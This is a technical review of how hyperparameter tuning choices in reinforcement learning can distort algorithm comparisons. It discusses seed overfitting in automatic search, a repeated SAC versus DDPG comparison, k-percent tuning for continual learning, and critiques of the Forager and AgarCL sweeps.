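Switching from per-environment tuning to one setting for all environments lowered normalized scores by almost 0.4 in the worst cases. The drop was larger for the tile-coding algorithms, and the researchers attribute this to those algorithms having 72 settings, compared with 48 for the deep agents. With more settings to choose from, an algorithm can fit each environment more closely. This is reasonable, but the two kinds of algorithm differ in many other ways, and a test with the same number of settings for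 each would have been more convincing.

The team also measured how much performance DQN loses when a small sample leads to the wrong setting. With ten or fewer tuning runs, the performance loss was several times larger for per-environment tuning than for the benchmark's rule. They call this loss a bias, but they define it as the gap between the true average of the best setting and that of the chosen one. Rerunning the chosen setting on fresh seeds would measure that gap only if the best setting's true average were already known.

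Tuning on only some of the environments was much less reliable. Atari researchers have often followed a suggestion to tune on five of the 57 games. When the team simulated a similar approach, tuning on two of the six environments with three runs per setting, only about 40% of the simulated papers found the correct overall order. QLearning and ESARSA were the hardest to tell apart and remained indistinguishable even with four tuning environments and 100 runs per setting, so the main problem was which environments had been left out.

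In their guide, Patterson and colleagues suggest a way to estimate this risk. The experimenter leaves out one environment, tunes on the others and scores the chosen setting in the one left out, then repeats this for every environment. The average score predicts how well a setting tuned on all of them would do in a new environment, as long as it resembles the old ones. They knew of nobody who had tried this, and they warn that it might have its own biases.

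The largest demonstration of the benchmark compared two kinds of exploration noise in DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control: Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which tends to push in the same direction for several steps, and uncorrelated Gaussian noise, which is drawn independently at each step. Earlier papers had replaced Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise with Gaussian noise and reported no difference, but showed no evidence. The researchers tested 36 settings in 28 environments with three runs each, then ran the winner 30 times per environment.

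The two versions of DDPG showed no meaningful difference overall. The version with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise was ahead in only 10 of the 28 environments, and far ahead in only one, a task where a two-legged robot has to run. Averaging over 840 runs makes a large overall difference unlikely at the chosen setting. However, the setting chosen for both versions had the smallest critic step size in the grid, 0.0001, and the largest ratio of actor to critic step size, so it is unknown whether the result would hold at smaller critic step sizes.

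### Automatic search and the choice of tuning seeds

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) tested automatic alternatives to grid search and checked whether the settings these tools found still worked on new seeds. Random search tries settings at random and keeps the best. DEHB tries many settings in short runs, gives the promising ones longer runs, and combines good settings into new ones. PB2 trains several agents side by side, replaces the worst with copies of the best, and adjusts their hyperparameters as training continues.

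The researchers first ran PPO, DQN and SAC across a range of hyperparameter values with five seeds each. Scores averaged over seeds mostly rose and fell smoothly as a hyperparameter changed, but scores from individual seeds were much less orderly. A lucky seed at a mediocre setting could beat every seed at a setting that was better on average, so a designer who tuned on that seed would have picked the worse setting.

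They then let each tool tune up to 11 hyperparameters with a budget of ten full training runs. Each tool tuned on one seed, and they tested the chosen settings on ten other seeds. Lower scores are better in the results below.

| | PPO on Acrobot, tuning seed | PPO on Acrobot, new seeds | SAC on Pendulum, tuning seed | SAC on Pendulum, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78 | 137 | 89 | 168 |
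| DEHB | 71 | 341 | 112 | 151 |
| PB2 | 305 | 354 | 78 | 841 |

In both tasks, the tool that ranked first on the tuning seed was not the best on new seeds. On Pendulum, PB2 fell from first to last. These rankings compare tuning tools, but a comparison of learning algorithms would have the same problem if each algorithm were scored on its own tuning seed.

Tuning with more seeds helped only sometimes. Random search on Acrobot scored 99 on new seeds after tuning with three seeds, 117 with five and 100 with ten. On Pendulum it scored 159, 398 and 150. The five-seed Pendulum result had a standard deviation of 486 across repetitions of the search, so one or two failed searches may account for most of it. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder, but the results are too noisy to show how many seeds are best.

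In a second experiment, the tools had 64 full runs to tune PPO on three simulated robots in Brax. Each tool searched three times with five tuning seeds. The team then tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds and compared the results with those from Brax's default settings. Here, higher scores are better.

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied settings | 3,448 | 6,904 | 3,235 |
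| DEHB, tuning seeds | 7,170 | 8,202 | 4,338 |
| DEHB, new seeds | 4,696 | 8,039 | 5,205 |
| Random search, tuning seeds | 6,344 | 7,891 | 2,932 |
| Random search, new seeds | 669 | 950 | 325 |

Random search beat the supplied settings on Ant and HalfCheetah when scored on its tuning seeds, but it lost badly on all three robots when scored on new seeds. A researcher who reported tuning scores for a new method and test scores for the baseline could therefore claim an improvement when the new method was much worse.

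Selection alone can hardly explain a drop from 7,891 to 950, though. If every run scored either 0 or 8,000, a setting with a true average of 950 would score 8,000 on about 12% of seeds, and on all five tuning seeds only about once in 40,000 tries. Some other difference between the tuning and test runs probably contributed. In a few cases, such as DEHB on Humanoid, scores rose on new seeds, which shows how uncertain averages over three searches are.

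For grid search, the clearest comparison is on Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. Tuning IDAAC, an algorithm for these games, had originally taken 810 runs. With 64 runs, the automatic tuner DEHB scored 9.4 on Bigfish, compared with 6.8 for the published settings. It scored 3.9 against 4.1 on Climber and 8.7 against 11.8 on Plunder. Eimer and colleagues conclude that automatic tools can match or beat careful hand-tuning with less than a twelfth of the runs. The evidence supports this for some games, but it doesn't show how grid search compares at an equal budget, since nobody ran a grid with only 64 runs.

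DEHB saves computation by testing many candidate settings on short runs, the shortest being one hundredth of full length in these experiments. This works if settings that do well early in training also do well later, but that assumption can fail when an agent loses plasticity.

### A published comparison repeated with more seeds

Patterson and colleagues also repeated a well-known comparison of SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah. The 2018 paper that introduced SAC used five runs per algorithm and showed SAC scoring well above DDPG. When Patterson and colleagues used 30 runs and the published settings, SAC scored lower than in the original paper and varied more from run to run.

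They found that several examples in the SAC code began with 10,000 steps of random actions, a phase not described in the paper. Adding this phase brought SAC's average close to the published one, but the runs still varied more than the original five. Keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds gave a closer match. If scores are normally distributed, that selection raises the average by about 1.4 times the standard deviation across runs. The match doesn't show that the SAC team selected seeds, since five runs can also have similar scores by chance.

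The baseline mattered even more. The guide replaced DDPG's settings with tuned settings from a public code library and used Gaussian exploration noise. Without the random phase, DDPG was then competitive with SAC and probably better. The guide also reports a possible bug in the original DDPG code that may have disadvantaged it, so the reversal can't be attributed to tuning alone. The random phase significantly improved both algorithms, so giving it to only one of them could have made either one the winner.

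The guide recommends pairing runs so that fewer are needed to detect such differences. In each pair, both algorithms face the same starting states and other random events in the environment, and the experimenter analyses the difference between their scores. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with independent runs, which has the same effect as doubling the number of runs. Pairing requires giving the environment a random seed separate from the agent's. Otherwise, networks of different sizes use up different amounts of random numbers when they are created, and the agents start in different states even though their seeds are the same.

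## Experiments that limit tuning in continual learning

Most of the sweeps described so far tested each setting in the same environment and for as long as the agent would later run, which is called lifetime tuning. On Atari, for example, designers commonly test each setting for 200 million frames and then report the best setting's results over 200 million frames. Using more seeds makes such a comparison more reliable, but the setting is still chosen using the agent's whole lifetime. This is a problem specific to continual learning, where the agent is supposed to cope with changes its designer did not foresee.

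Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, argue that lifetime tuning hides the differences continual-learning researchers look for. Mesbahi, Mastikhina and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Tuning for the Unknown* that anyone who wants agents that adapt to unexpected situations must be willing to deploy them without first tuning them over their whole lifetime. Golnaz Mesbahi's 2024 master's thesis on k-percent evaluation describes the early experiments in detail.

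### What lifetime tuning gives away

The best exploration rate ε is higher when changes are frequent than when they are rare, as in the small exploration model. A designer who tests several values of ε over the agent's whole lifetime can find one that suits the rate of change without knowing that rate. The agent then seems to adapt well, partly because the designer tuned ε to the changes in advance.

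Mesbahi and colleagues make a similar point about hyperparameters in general. Depending on their values, DQN can learn very slowly and average out noise, or learn quickly and track a moving target. Lifetime tuning therefore lets the designer see the whole task before choosing which kind of learner to compare.

Outside a simulator, designers can rarely do this. The thesis gives the examples of heating and ventilation, data-centre cooling and water treatment, where a controller may run for weeks or months but its designer might have only a few days to try out settings before it goes into use.

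The argument is weaker if someone can retune the agent later. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) write in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that most deployed systems stop learning once training ends, and that operators retrain them when performance gets worse. Each retraining is a chance to choose a new step size. Behdin et al. think such systems should keep learning instead, and they identify four sources of change after deployment. Limits on tuning matter most for agents that keep learning and that nobody will retune.

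### How k-percent tuning works

The alternative that Mesbahi and colleagues propose is k-percent tuning, which lets the designer see only the beginning of the agent's life:

1. Fix the lifetime at n steps and choose a percentage k. The agent must not make use of n.
2. Run every setting for the first kn/100 steps, with several seeds.
3. Score the settings on those steps alone and keep the best one.
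4. Start new agents with that setting, run them for all n steps without further tuning, and report how they do.

With a lifetime of 10 million steps and k = 1, each tuning run lasts 100,000 steps. The new agents in step 4 start from scratch, so they go through the opening phase again.

The team tried three rules for picking the best setting. The first uses AUC over the tuning window. The second uses average performance in the final 10% of the window, which gives less of an advantage to settings that start fast. The third selects the setting whose worst seed did best. For example, if setting A scores 0.90, 0.88 and 0.30 on three seeds and setting B scores 0.65, 0.63 and 0.60, A has the higher average, but the third rule selects B because its lowest score is higher. For some experiments, the team combined the last two rules by comparing worst seeds over the final 10%.

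The worst-seed rule gets stricter with more seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of ten is 1.54 below. The rule is therefore fair only if every algorithm is tuned with the same number of seeds.

### The four test environments

Mesbahi and colleagues tested DQN in three environments and SAC in a fourth.

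In Non-stationary Catch, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a 10-by-5 board to catch falling objects. It gets +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. Every 10,000 steps, two random entries in the agent's observation swap places, so it has to relearn part of what it sees. A perfect agent would catch everything, and one acting at random catches about 20%.

Continuing Cart-pole is the usual pole-balancing task, except that it never ends. When the pole falls, the environment sets it upright again and the agent keeps learning under the same rules.

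Jelly Bean World is an endless grid filled with coloured items. The agent sees the 11 by 11 block of squares around it and moves in four directions. Some items always give a reward of 0.1. The reward for others switches between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps, so the agent has to switch between avoiding and collecting them.

In the last environment, a simulated four-legged robot must walk for the first half of its lifetime and run for the second half. The team tuned SAC only on walking.

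| | Lifetime (steps) | Tuning window (steps) | Changes in the window | Changes in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 10 million | 100,000 | About 10 | About 1,000 |
| Cart-pole | 10 million | 100,000 | None | None |
| Jelly Bean World | 1.5 million | 300,000 | 1 | About 10 |
| Walking, then running | 1 million | 10,000, after 10,000 random steps | None | 1 |

The window in Jelly Bean World is 20% of the lifetime, which is long enough for the agent to experience both reward schemes once. In the other three environments, the window is 1% of the lifetime.

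### Which settings brief tuning chose

For Catch, the team compared the settings that DQN received from one-percent tuning with those from tuning over the whole lifetime.

| | Lifetime tuning | 1%, AUC | 1%, final 10% | 1%, worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Exploration rate ε | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Adam's β₂ | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Steps before learning starts | 1,000 | 256 | 1,000 | 256 |

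All three rules chose a step size ten times larger than lifetime tuning did. This fits the earlier finding that short runs tend to favour large steps when a learner starts from scratch. It also roughly matches the square-root rule from language models, though this grid included only powers of ten.

In Cart-pole, one-percent tuning selected ε = 0.01 and lifetime tuning selected 0.1. Random actions reduce reward immediately, while much of their benefit may come later, so over a short window they seem to do more harm than good. The team tried only these two exploration rates, so the experiment shows the direction of the change but not the best ε in either case.

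The briefly tuned agents learned quickly and then collapsed. In both Catch and Cart-pole, DQN's performance fell after about 100,000 steps, when the tuning window ended. None of the three selection rules prevented this, although the worst-seed rule did better than the others in Catch. The reason may be that the settings it produced included β₂ = 0.9, the value Lyle and colleagues used to stop Adam from diverging after a sudden change, or that they included a larger ε.

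The collapse in Cart-pole is surprising because nothing in that environment changes. An agent that balances well fills its replay memory with nearly upright poles, so it may gradually lose the ability to recover from a bad position. A higher ε would keep some of those bad positions in the memory. The team didn't test this possible explanation, but the result shows that a short tuning run can mislead a designer even without unforeseen changes.

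In Catch, however, the tuning window contained about ten changes of the same kind as the later ones, and the chosen settings still failed. Tuning on a few changes evidently doesn't guarantee settings that work for hundreds.

DQN showed the same pattern in Jelly Bean World. Tuning on 20% of the agent's lifetime gave a step size of 0.001, compared with the default of 0.0001. The tuned agent did better than the default agent at first but worse over its whole lifetime. SAC tuned on 1% of the robot's life learned to walk faster than SAC with its default settings, but the tuned agent's performance then dropped, and it learned almost nothing about running.

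The SAC result is weak evidence about the step size alone, because the tuned agent also had a different replay memory size. Its step size was 0.001 instead of the default 0.0003, and its memory held 10,000 transitions instead of the default million. The sweep couldn't have selected either default, because the grid didn't include the default step size and its largest memory was 10,000. Each tuning run also lasted only 20,000 steps, which was too short to show much benefit from a larger memory. The small memory may have done as much harm later as the large step size.

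### The mitigations

Researchers have proposed many changes to deep learning algorithms to prevent loss of plasticity. Several address hidden units that stop working. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If its input becomes negative for everything the agent sees, the unit always outputs zero and its incoming weights get no gradient, so it may never recover. Other changes address weight growth, which lowers the effective step size and can do other damage.

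| Mitigation | What it does |
|---|---|
| L2 regularization | Adds λ‖w‖² to the loss, where w is the vector of weights, which pulls the weights towards zero |
| L2 towards initial weights | Adds λ‖w − w₀‖² instead, which pulls the weights back to their random starting values w₀ |
| CReLU | Replaces each ReLU output with a pair, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so that one of the two is active whenever x isn't zero |
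| Layer normalization | Subtracts the average of a layer's signals and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input |
| Weight normalization | Splits weights into a length and a direction, and trains the two separately |
| Shrink and Perturb | Regularly multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 and adds a little random noise |
| ReDo | Regularly looks for units that are almost inactive, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero |
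| PT-DQN | Splits the value estimate between a slow network and a fast one |

PT-DQN (permanent-transient DQN) estimates values by adding the outputs of its two networks. The transient network learns quickly, correcting the remaining error in the sum. Periodically, the permanent network trains on the combined estimates, usually with a smaller step size, and the algorithm then resets the transient network or shrinks its weights. This is meant to build up general knowledge in the permanent network while keeping the transient network able to learn something new.

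Mesbahi's thesis covers all of these mitigations except Shrink and Perturb and ReDo. Mitigations can add hyperparameters, such as the strength λ or the two step sizes of PT-DQN, so they can make an agent harder to tune even if they make learning more stable.

### How the order of the mitigations changed

Most of the mitigations improved on the briefly tuned DQN or SAC, but none was best everywhere.

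| | Catch, 1% | Cart-pole, 1% | Jelly Bean World, 20% | Walking, then running, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Good | Slowed the decline | Helped | Not enough by itself |
| L2 towards initial weights | Good | Slowed the decline | Helped most | Made SAC worse |
| CReLU | Good | Good only with the worst-seed rule | Good at first, then collapsed | Best single mitigation |
| Layer normalization | Failed except with the worst-seed rule | Good with every rule | Worse than the other mitigations | Not tested |
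| PT-DQN | Good | Steadier with AUC and the worst-seed rule | Helped | Not applicable |

The selection rule alone could therefore make a mitigation look useful or useless. In Cart-pole, a researcher who used AUC would have concluded that CReLU performs poorly, but one who used the worst seed would have recommended it. In Catch, the same two rules led to different conclusions about layer normalization.

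Mesbahi and colleagues also tested the effect of k by repeating the experiment in Jelly Bean World with k = 1, 5, 10 and 20. With one-percent tuning, layer normalization did fairly well and CReLU did poorly. As the tuning window grew, CReLU improved and layer normalization got worse, ending up behind CReLU at 20%. The two agents, the environment and the grid stayed the same, so the length of the tuning runs caused the ranking to reverse. Some of the change may be chance, because the team used only five seeds for tuning and ten for the final runs.

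With k = 20, CReLU collapsed after the third change of rewards, at 450,000 steps. The tuning window had ended at 300,000 steps, so the designer would have seen only the good performance before the collapse.

In Cart-pole, by contrast, layer normalization and PT-DQN performed about equally well at every k from 1 to 100. The thesis calls these two methods more robust and therefore more desirable. That seems reasonable for PT-DQN, which helped in all three DQN environments. The case is weaker for layer normalization, which failed in Catch under two of the three rules and performed worse as k increased in Jelly Bean World.

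More tuning data didn't always lead to a better choice. Standard DQN generally improved as k rose, but CReLU in Cart-pole did better over its lifetime when tuned on 5% of it than on 10%. Over the first 10% of the lifetime, the setting chosen with k = 10 kept the pole up on 99.42% of steps, compared with 99.26% for the setting chosen with k = 5. Over the first 5%, the k = 5 setting did better, with 99.21% compared with 99.11%.

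The thesis treats these gaps as tiny and suggests that more seeds or a more reliable selection rule might help. But the score makes the gaps look smaller than they are. Over the first 10%, the two settings dropped the pole 58 and 74 times per 10,000 steps, a difference of more than a quarter. More seeds would show whether such a gap is real, but adding seeds in the short window can't show whether the order changes later in the agent's life.

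The team also looked for properties of the networks that might explain the collapses. Agents with mitigations tended to earn less reward when their weights had grown large or moved far from their starting values, and mostly earned more when a larger share of their gradients were non-zero. These relationships varied in strength across agents and environments, so none is a reliable warning sign. Large step sizes also tend to move weights further, so the correlations don't show whether distance from the starting weights caused the poor performance or an unsuitable step size caused both.

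### Equal under lifetime tuning, different under limited tuning

In their 2025 paper, Mesbahi and colleagues tested DQN and SAC in several continuing and non-stationary environments. All the algorithms succeeded about equally well with lifetime tuning, but recent continual-learning algorithms outperformed the standard ones when tuning was limited to a fraction of the agent's lifetime. They suggest that progress in continual reinforcement learning has looked mixed because researchers have been comparing algorithms under conditions in which a well-tuned standard agent does just as well.

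Changing the tuning method turns a tie into a lead here, but does not reverse a ranking. The effect is still large, since the same algorithms can support either the conclusion that mitigations make no difference or the conclusion that they help a lot.

The two conclusions are useful to different designers. A designer who can test every setting over an agent's full lifetime may not need a mitigation and could just use DQN with a smaller step size, while one who can't has a reason to prefer an algorithm that still works when the step size is wrong. Adkins and colleagues measured a similar trade-off across environments, where some versions of PPO looked better or worse depending on whether the experimenter could retune them. In continual learning, the beginning of an agent's life and the rest of it take the place of different environments.

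The thesis also reports that, in many cases, performance eventually dropped even with a mitigation when the team extended the agent's lifetime. So a mitigation that looks successful over 10 million steps may only have postponed a decline that a longer experiment would show.

### Objections to k-percent tuning

One objection is that k is arbitrary. Mesbahi and colleagues agree that it depends on the problem and the research question. They suggest a window long enough for the agent to perform fairly well and meet some of the changes, but not all of them. This allows a wide range of values. They used 1% in Catch and 20% in Jelly Bean World, and Forager's designers chose 10%. Since k affected which of CReLU and layer normalization ranked higher, a researcher could pick the value that makes a preferred method look better. Publishing results for several values of k, as the thesis does for all three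 of its DQN environments, is a good defence against this.

A percentage alone can also be misleading. A window of 100,000 steps is 1% of a life of 10 million steps and 10% of a life of 1 million, but the designer sees the same data in both cases. The number of steps and the number of changes in the window are better measures of what the designer knows than k is.

The window may also contain no change at all, as with the robot that had only walked during tuning. If two settings perform equally well in the window and differ only afterwards, tuning can't identify the better one. Defenders of the method can reply that it is meant to test agents on unforeseen changes, but in such cases the result depends on luck and on which settings were in the grid. If the team had left step sizes of 0.001 and above out of the grid for Catch, one-percent tuning couldn't have chosen them, and DQN might not have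 collapsed.

This points to a gap in the method, which limits how long the designer may test each setting but not what the designer already knows when choosing the grid. Someone who has read that 0.0001 works well in long runs can include only values near it. Default settings also reflect this kind of knowledge. In Jelly Bean World and the robot task, they outlasted the tuned settings, so a designer who had skipped tuning would have done better. But those defaults came from other researchers' tuning, often over full-length runs.

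The total amount of tuning is also much more than 1% of a lifetime. The grid for DQN in Catch had 960 combinations, and the team used ten seeds per setting. If they ran the full grid, that would be 960 million steps, or the equivalent of 96 complete lifetimes, all spent on the opening phase. Nobody could do this with a real water treatment plant. The thesis says it aims to encourage better algorithms, not to provide a way to tune deployed ones, so this doesn't invalidate the experiments, but it does make them less realistic than they sound.

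The searches also differed between algorithms. In Jelly Bean World, the grid had 48 combinations for standard DQN, 144 for each of the two L2 methods and 432 for PT-DQN. In Catch, PT-DQN had 448 combinations and three tuning seeds, while DQN had 960 combinations and ten seeds. The final scores come from separate full-length runs, but this doesn't remove the advantage of a larger search. Here a larger grid may also contain more settings that do well early and fail later, so it is hard to say which algorithm benefited.

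Perhaps the most important objection is that a method may win only because it tolerates a bad step size. In Catch, one-percent tuning gave DQN a step size ten times larger than lifetime tuning did. A mitigation that keeps the network stable at a step size of 0.001 would then beat standard DQN without being any better at following changes. The thesis raises this possibility for SAC, noting that normalization allows larger step sizes, which may be why weight normalization worked well with CReLU. The tie under lifetime tuning supports the same reading, because it suggests that standard agents can keep up once they have a suitable setting.

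Tolerating a bad step size is an advantage for an agent that nobody can retune, but it differs from preserving the ability to learn, and the two could lead researchers to different remedies. Researchers could distinguish them by running every algorithm for its full lifetime at each step size and publishing the sensitivity curves. A mitigation that only widens the curve makes the agent more tolerant, while one that also raises the peak helps even a well-tuned agent. Another useful baseline would be standard DQN with a step size several times smaller than the one that performed best in the tuning window.

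### Tuning on one scenario and testing on another

Supervised continual learning has a similar problem. In class-incremental learning, a network learns to recognize a few classes of images at a time and must still recognize the earlier ones. Researchers usually tune hyperparameters and report results on the same sequence of tasks. Cha and Cho (2024) argue in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* that this overestimates how well the algorithms learn continually, and that such tuning isn't feasible in real applications.

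Researchers tuned each algorithm on one scenario and tested the chosen setting on another. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods fell short of their reported results. This supports the worry about tuning and testing on the same stream of data, and does so with far more algorithms than Mesbahi's team tested. But the lower scores don't by themselves show that the published ranking is wrong, since it would stay the same if every method had lost the same amount.

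Cha and Cho hide the test data but let the designer see a complete scenario, whereas with k-percent tuning the designer sees only the start of a run in the evaluation environment. With Cha and Cho's approach, the designer would therefore probably notice if a step size caused a collapse late in a long sequence, but would miss it with k-percent tuning.

Holding back a scenario would change little in an environment such as Catch, where the swaps are random and fresh seeds already give the agent a new sequence of changes. Lifetime tuning would still let the designer fit the hyperparameters to how often the changes come, how large they are and how long the agent has to cope with them. The test scenario would need a different rate or kind of change to prevent this. For example, a designer could tune on full lifetimes with a swap every 10,000 steps and then test with swaps every 2,000 or every 50,000.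 This would avoid the bias of short runs and still test the agent on something it wasn't tuned for, but only in environments where the designer can simulate many complete lifetimes.

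## What published continual-learning comparisons swept

The extent to which tuning distorts published results depends on what researchers swept and for how long. Forager is the most useful case because Tang and colleagues published every agent's grid and the values they chose from it, so readers can work out which conclusions might change with a different sweep.

### Forager's switching task

In the main task, the agent walks around a world with two regions of mushrooms and sees only the 9-by-9 block of squares around it. At first, purple mushrooms in the top region are worth +4 and orange ones −2, while every mushroom in the bottom region is worth −8 or −14. After 250,000 steps, the large penalties move to the top region, and orange mushrooms in the bottom region become worth +4. The rewards continue to alternate every 250,000 steps. The mushrooms look the same in both regions, so an agent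 without memory has to relearn its behaviour after every switch.

The team used k-percent tuning with k = 10 and ten runs per setting, then ran each chosen setting 30 times for the full 10 million steps. Each tuning run lasted 1 million steps and included three of the 39 switches in a full lifetime. Tuning therefore exposed the agents to both reward schemes, but not to the cumulative effect of many switches.

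DQN's performance fell slightly over its lifetime, while PPO's fell dramatically. Stopping both agents' learning after 5 million steps lowered their rewards further, so both had still been adapting. CReLU, L2 regularization towards initial weights, and ReDo significantly improved DQN, but ordinary L2, Shrink and Perturb, and PT-DQN did not. For PPO, L2 towards initial weights prevented the decline, and both ordinary L2 and Shrink and Perturb largely prevented it.

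Memory helped more. DQN with a running average of recent rewards as an extra input matched DQN with ReDo, its best mitigation. The best learning agent was RTU-PPO, a version of PPO with a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. It performed nearly as well as a search program that knew the position and value of every mushroom.

The protocol has several strengths. Unmodified DQN could use the same step sizes and exploration rates as its modified versions. All the agents used layer normalization, so no mitigation scored higher just because it added layer normalization. The final results include 95% confidence intervals.

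### What the sweeps chose

The sweep for each DQN-based agent covered five step sizes, from 0.00003 to 0.003, and three exploration rates (0.05, 0.1 and 0.25). That makes 15 settings per agent, multiplied by the number of values tested for any hyperparameters specific to that agent.

| Agent | Settings | Chosen step size | Chosen ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 15 | 0.003 (largest) | 0.1 |
| CReLU | 15 | 0.003 (largest) | 0.1 |
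| L2 | 60 | 0.003 (largest) | 0.1 |
| L2 towards initial weights | 60 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| ReDo | 60 | 0.003 (largest) | 0.1 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 60 | 0.001 | 0.25 (largest) |
| DQN with reward memory | 15 per memory decay rate | 0.003 (largest) | 0.1 |
| Recurrent DQN | 15 | 0.0001 | 0.25 (largest) |
| PT-DQN | 135 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Five of the nine agents got the largest step size in the grid. Under Patterson and colleagues' rule, the team should have widened the range because scores peaked at its edge. But a larger value that scored better over the first million steps might still have done worse over a lifetime, as the results in Catch showed. The best lifetime step size for DQN in Forager could therefore be above or below 0.003.

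A large step size from a short sweep doesn't always lead to a collapse. In a much bigger Forager world whose rewards never change, Tang and colleagues tried five step sizes for 1% of the agent's lifetime and again got the largest, 0.001. DQN then showed no obvious decline over 10 million steps. (In that experiment, ε fell from 1 to 0.05 over 80% of training. If this means 80% of each run, the tuned agents stopped exploring heavily after 80,000 steps and the final ones only after 8 million, so they followed quite different schedules.)

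Seven of the nine agents used ε = 0.1, the middle value. This is far above the 0.005 that the small exploration model gives for changes every 250,000 steps, but that model does not account for the need to travel.

The two exceptions make comparisons harder. With four actions, an agent with ε = 0.25 takes an action other than its highest-valued one on about 19% of steps, compared with 7.5% at ε = 0.1. Recurrent DQN combined the highest exploration rate with the lowest step size of the nine agents, so its high ε may partly compensate for slow learning. Both exceptions used the highest ε in the grid, so an even higher value might have suited them better.

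The PPO grids were larger. PPO and RTU-PPO each had 27 settings, PPO with reward memory had 54, the two L2 methods had 81 each, and Shrink and Perturb had 108. The sweep selected an actor step size of 0.0003 for PPO and 0.001, the largest available, for its three mitigations and the version with reward memory. It selected the lowest entropy coefficient in the grid, 0.01, for all the agents except RTU-PPO.

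### Which Forager conclusions could change

RTU-PPO's lead seems least likely to be a result of tuning. Its sweep covered no more settings than plain PPO's and fewer than that of any of PPO's mitigations, so a larger search doesn't explain the lead. Its critic step size was 0.003, a hundred times that of plain PPO, but PPO's sweep also included that value. Simple reward memory also helped both DQN and PPO, which supports the team's view that memory was what the agents lacked.

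CReLU outperformed DQN in a well-controlled comparison, in which both were tuned over the same 15 settings and ended up with the same values. But this shows only that CReLU is better at a step size of 0.003. If DQN does best over a lifetime at 0.001 or 0.0003, CReLU may mainly have helped it tolerate an unsuitable step size.

L2 towards initial weights is harder to judge, because its chosen step size, 0.001, was a third of DQN's, and that difference could explain some of its lead. Shrink and Perturb and PT-DQN also used 0.001 but did not significantly beat DQN. This suggests that a smaller step size was not enough by itself, though both methods also change the agent in other ways.

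ReDo ran on a slightly different network from DQN's. Its layer normalization came after each ReLU, and the previous action and reward entered one layer later. ReDo also looked for inactive units in the normalized signals, where a dead unit's signal is usually no longer zero, so it may have missed many dead units. The network could therefore account for some of the gain that the team credits to the resets. Running DQN on ReDo's network without resets would show how much.

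The negative results may reflect poor settings for the mitigations themselves. Shrink and Perturb multiplied the weights by 0.8 or 0.9 every 10,000 steps. Even at 0.9, the weights would shrink to 7% of their size between two switches if training did not rebuild them at all. A factor closer to 1 might have worked better for DQN, although the same two values were good enough to help PPO.

PT-DQN was tuned over nine times as many settings as DQN and still did not significantly beat it. But the ratio chosen between the step sizes of its permanent and transient networks was 0.00001, the smallest available. With a main step size of 0.001, the permanent network's step size would be 0.00000001, so that network may hardly have learned anything. The result is therefore only weak evidence against combining a slow network with a fast one.

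PPO's severe decline may also depend on its actor step size. In the tuning window, 0.0003 beat 0.0001, but PPO might have declined less over 39 switches with the smaller value. The three mitigations declined less than plain PPO even though their actor step size was more than three times as large, so a smaller step size can't explain their success.

Tang and colleagues did not sweep Adam's β₂ in the switching task, keeping it at 0.999 for every agent. Lyle and colleagues had lowered it to 0.9 as part of their remedy for divergence after sudden changes. In a separate experiment with unchanging rewards, Tang and colleagues included 0.9 in their sweep and selected it for the 9-by-9 view and every larger one. A lower value in the switching task might have helped plain DQN and PPO most, since they had no mitigation.

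Sensitivity curves would resolve many of these questions, but the paper has none. A good start would be to run DQN, CReLU, L2 regularization towards initial weights and ReDo for the full 10 million steps at six step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.03. With 30 runs per agent and step size, this would take 720 runs, and repeating DQN with β₂ = 0.9 would add 180. If DQN's best score then matched a mitigation's, the published gap would reflect how DQN was tuned. If the mitigation still scored higher, its advantage would be much more convincing.

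In the hardest Forager task, where new kinds of mushrooms keep replacing old ones, the sweep instead selected the smallest actor step size in the grid, 0.0001, for all four PPO-based agents. These agents stopped improving early and finished with similar scores, so a wider grid could easily change their order.

### AgarCL: settings borrowed from a smaller game

AgarCL is a platform based on Agar.io, an online game in which players steer cells that grow by eating pellets and smaller cells. In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026) trained DQN, PPO and SAC on the full game for 160 million frames, and none learned to play it effectively. They reused each algorithm's best setting from a simpler game with scattered pellets and no opponents. They did not tune on the full game, because that would fit the agents to a horizon of 160 million frames, and a continual learner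 should have no fixed horizon.

The preprint *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) tuned its algorithms separately on each mini-game. Each setting got three runs of 20 million frames, and the setting with the best return over the last 100 episodes then got ten new runs. The DQN grid had 64 settings, which covered four step sizes and two kinds of exploration. The PPO grid had up to 3,456 combinations, which the team cut to 192 for most tasks after examining how sensitive the scores were to the hyperparameters. Two of the final PPO settings contain values from neither grid, such as four passes over the data when the grids had at least ten.

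The team reused settings from a continual mini-game, where PPO's step size was 0.00001. In a related mini-game, where the agent starts large and steadily loses mass, as large cells do in the full game, the step size was 0.0003, which is 30 times larger. The agents' failure on the full game was therefore shown for only one setting per algorithm, which the team had not tuned on that game. The mini-games give better evidence that AgarCL is hard, because the agents also failed to beat simple opponents after the team had tuned them for that task.

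The team did not sweep DQN's exploration rate, but they did change how it explored. In the six continual pellet games, DQN used εz-greedy, which repeats a random action for several steps. A sweep of ε alone would have missed this improvement. The team had found ordinary ε-greedy exploration ineffective without regular resets, which fits the calculation for Forager, where an agent rarely makes several random moves in the same direction.

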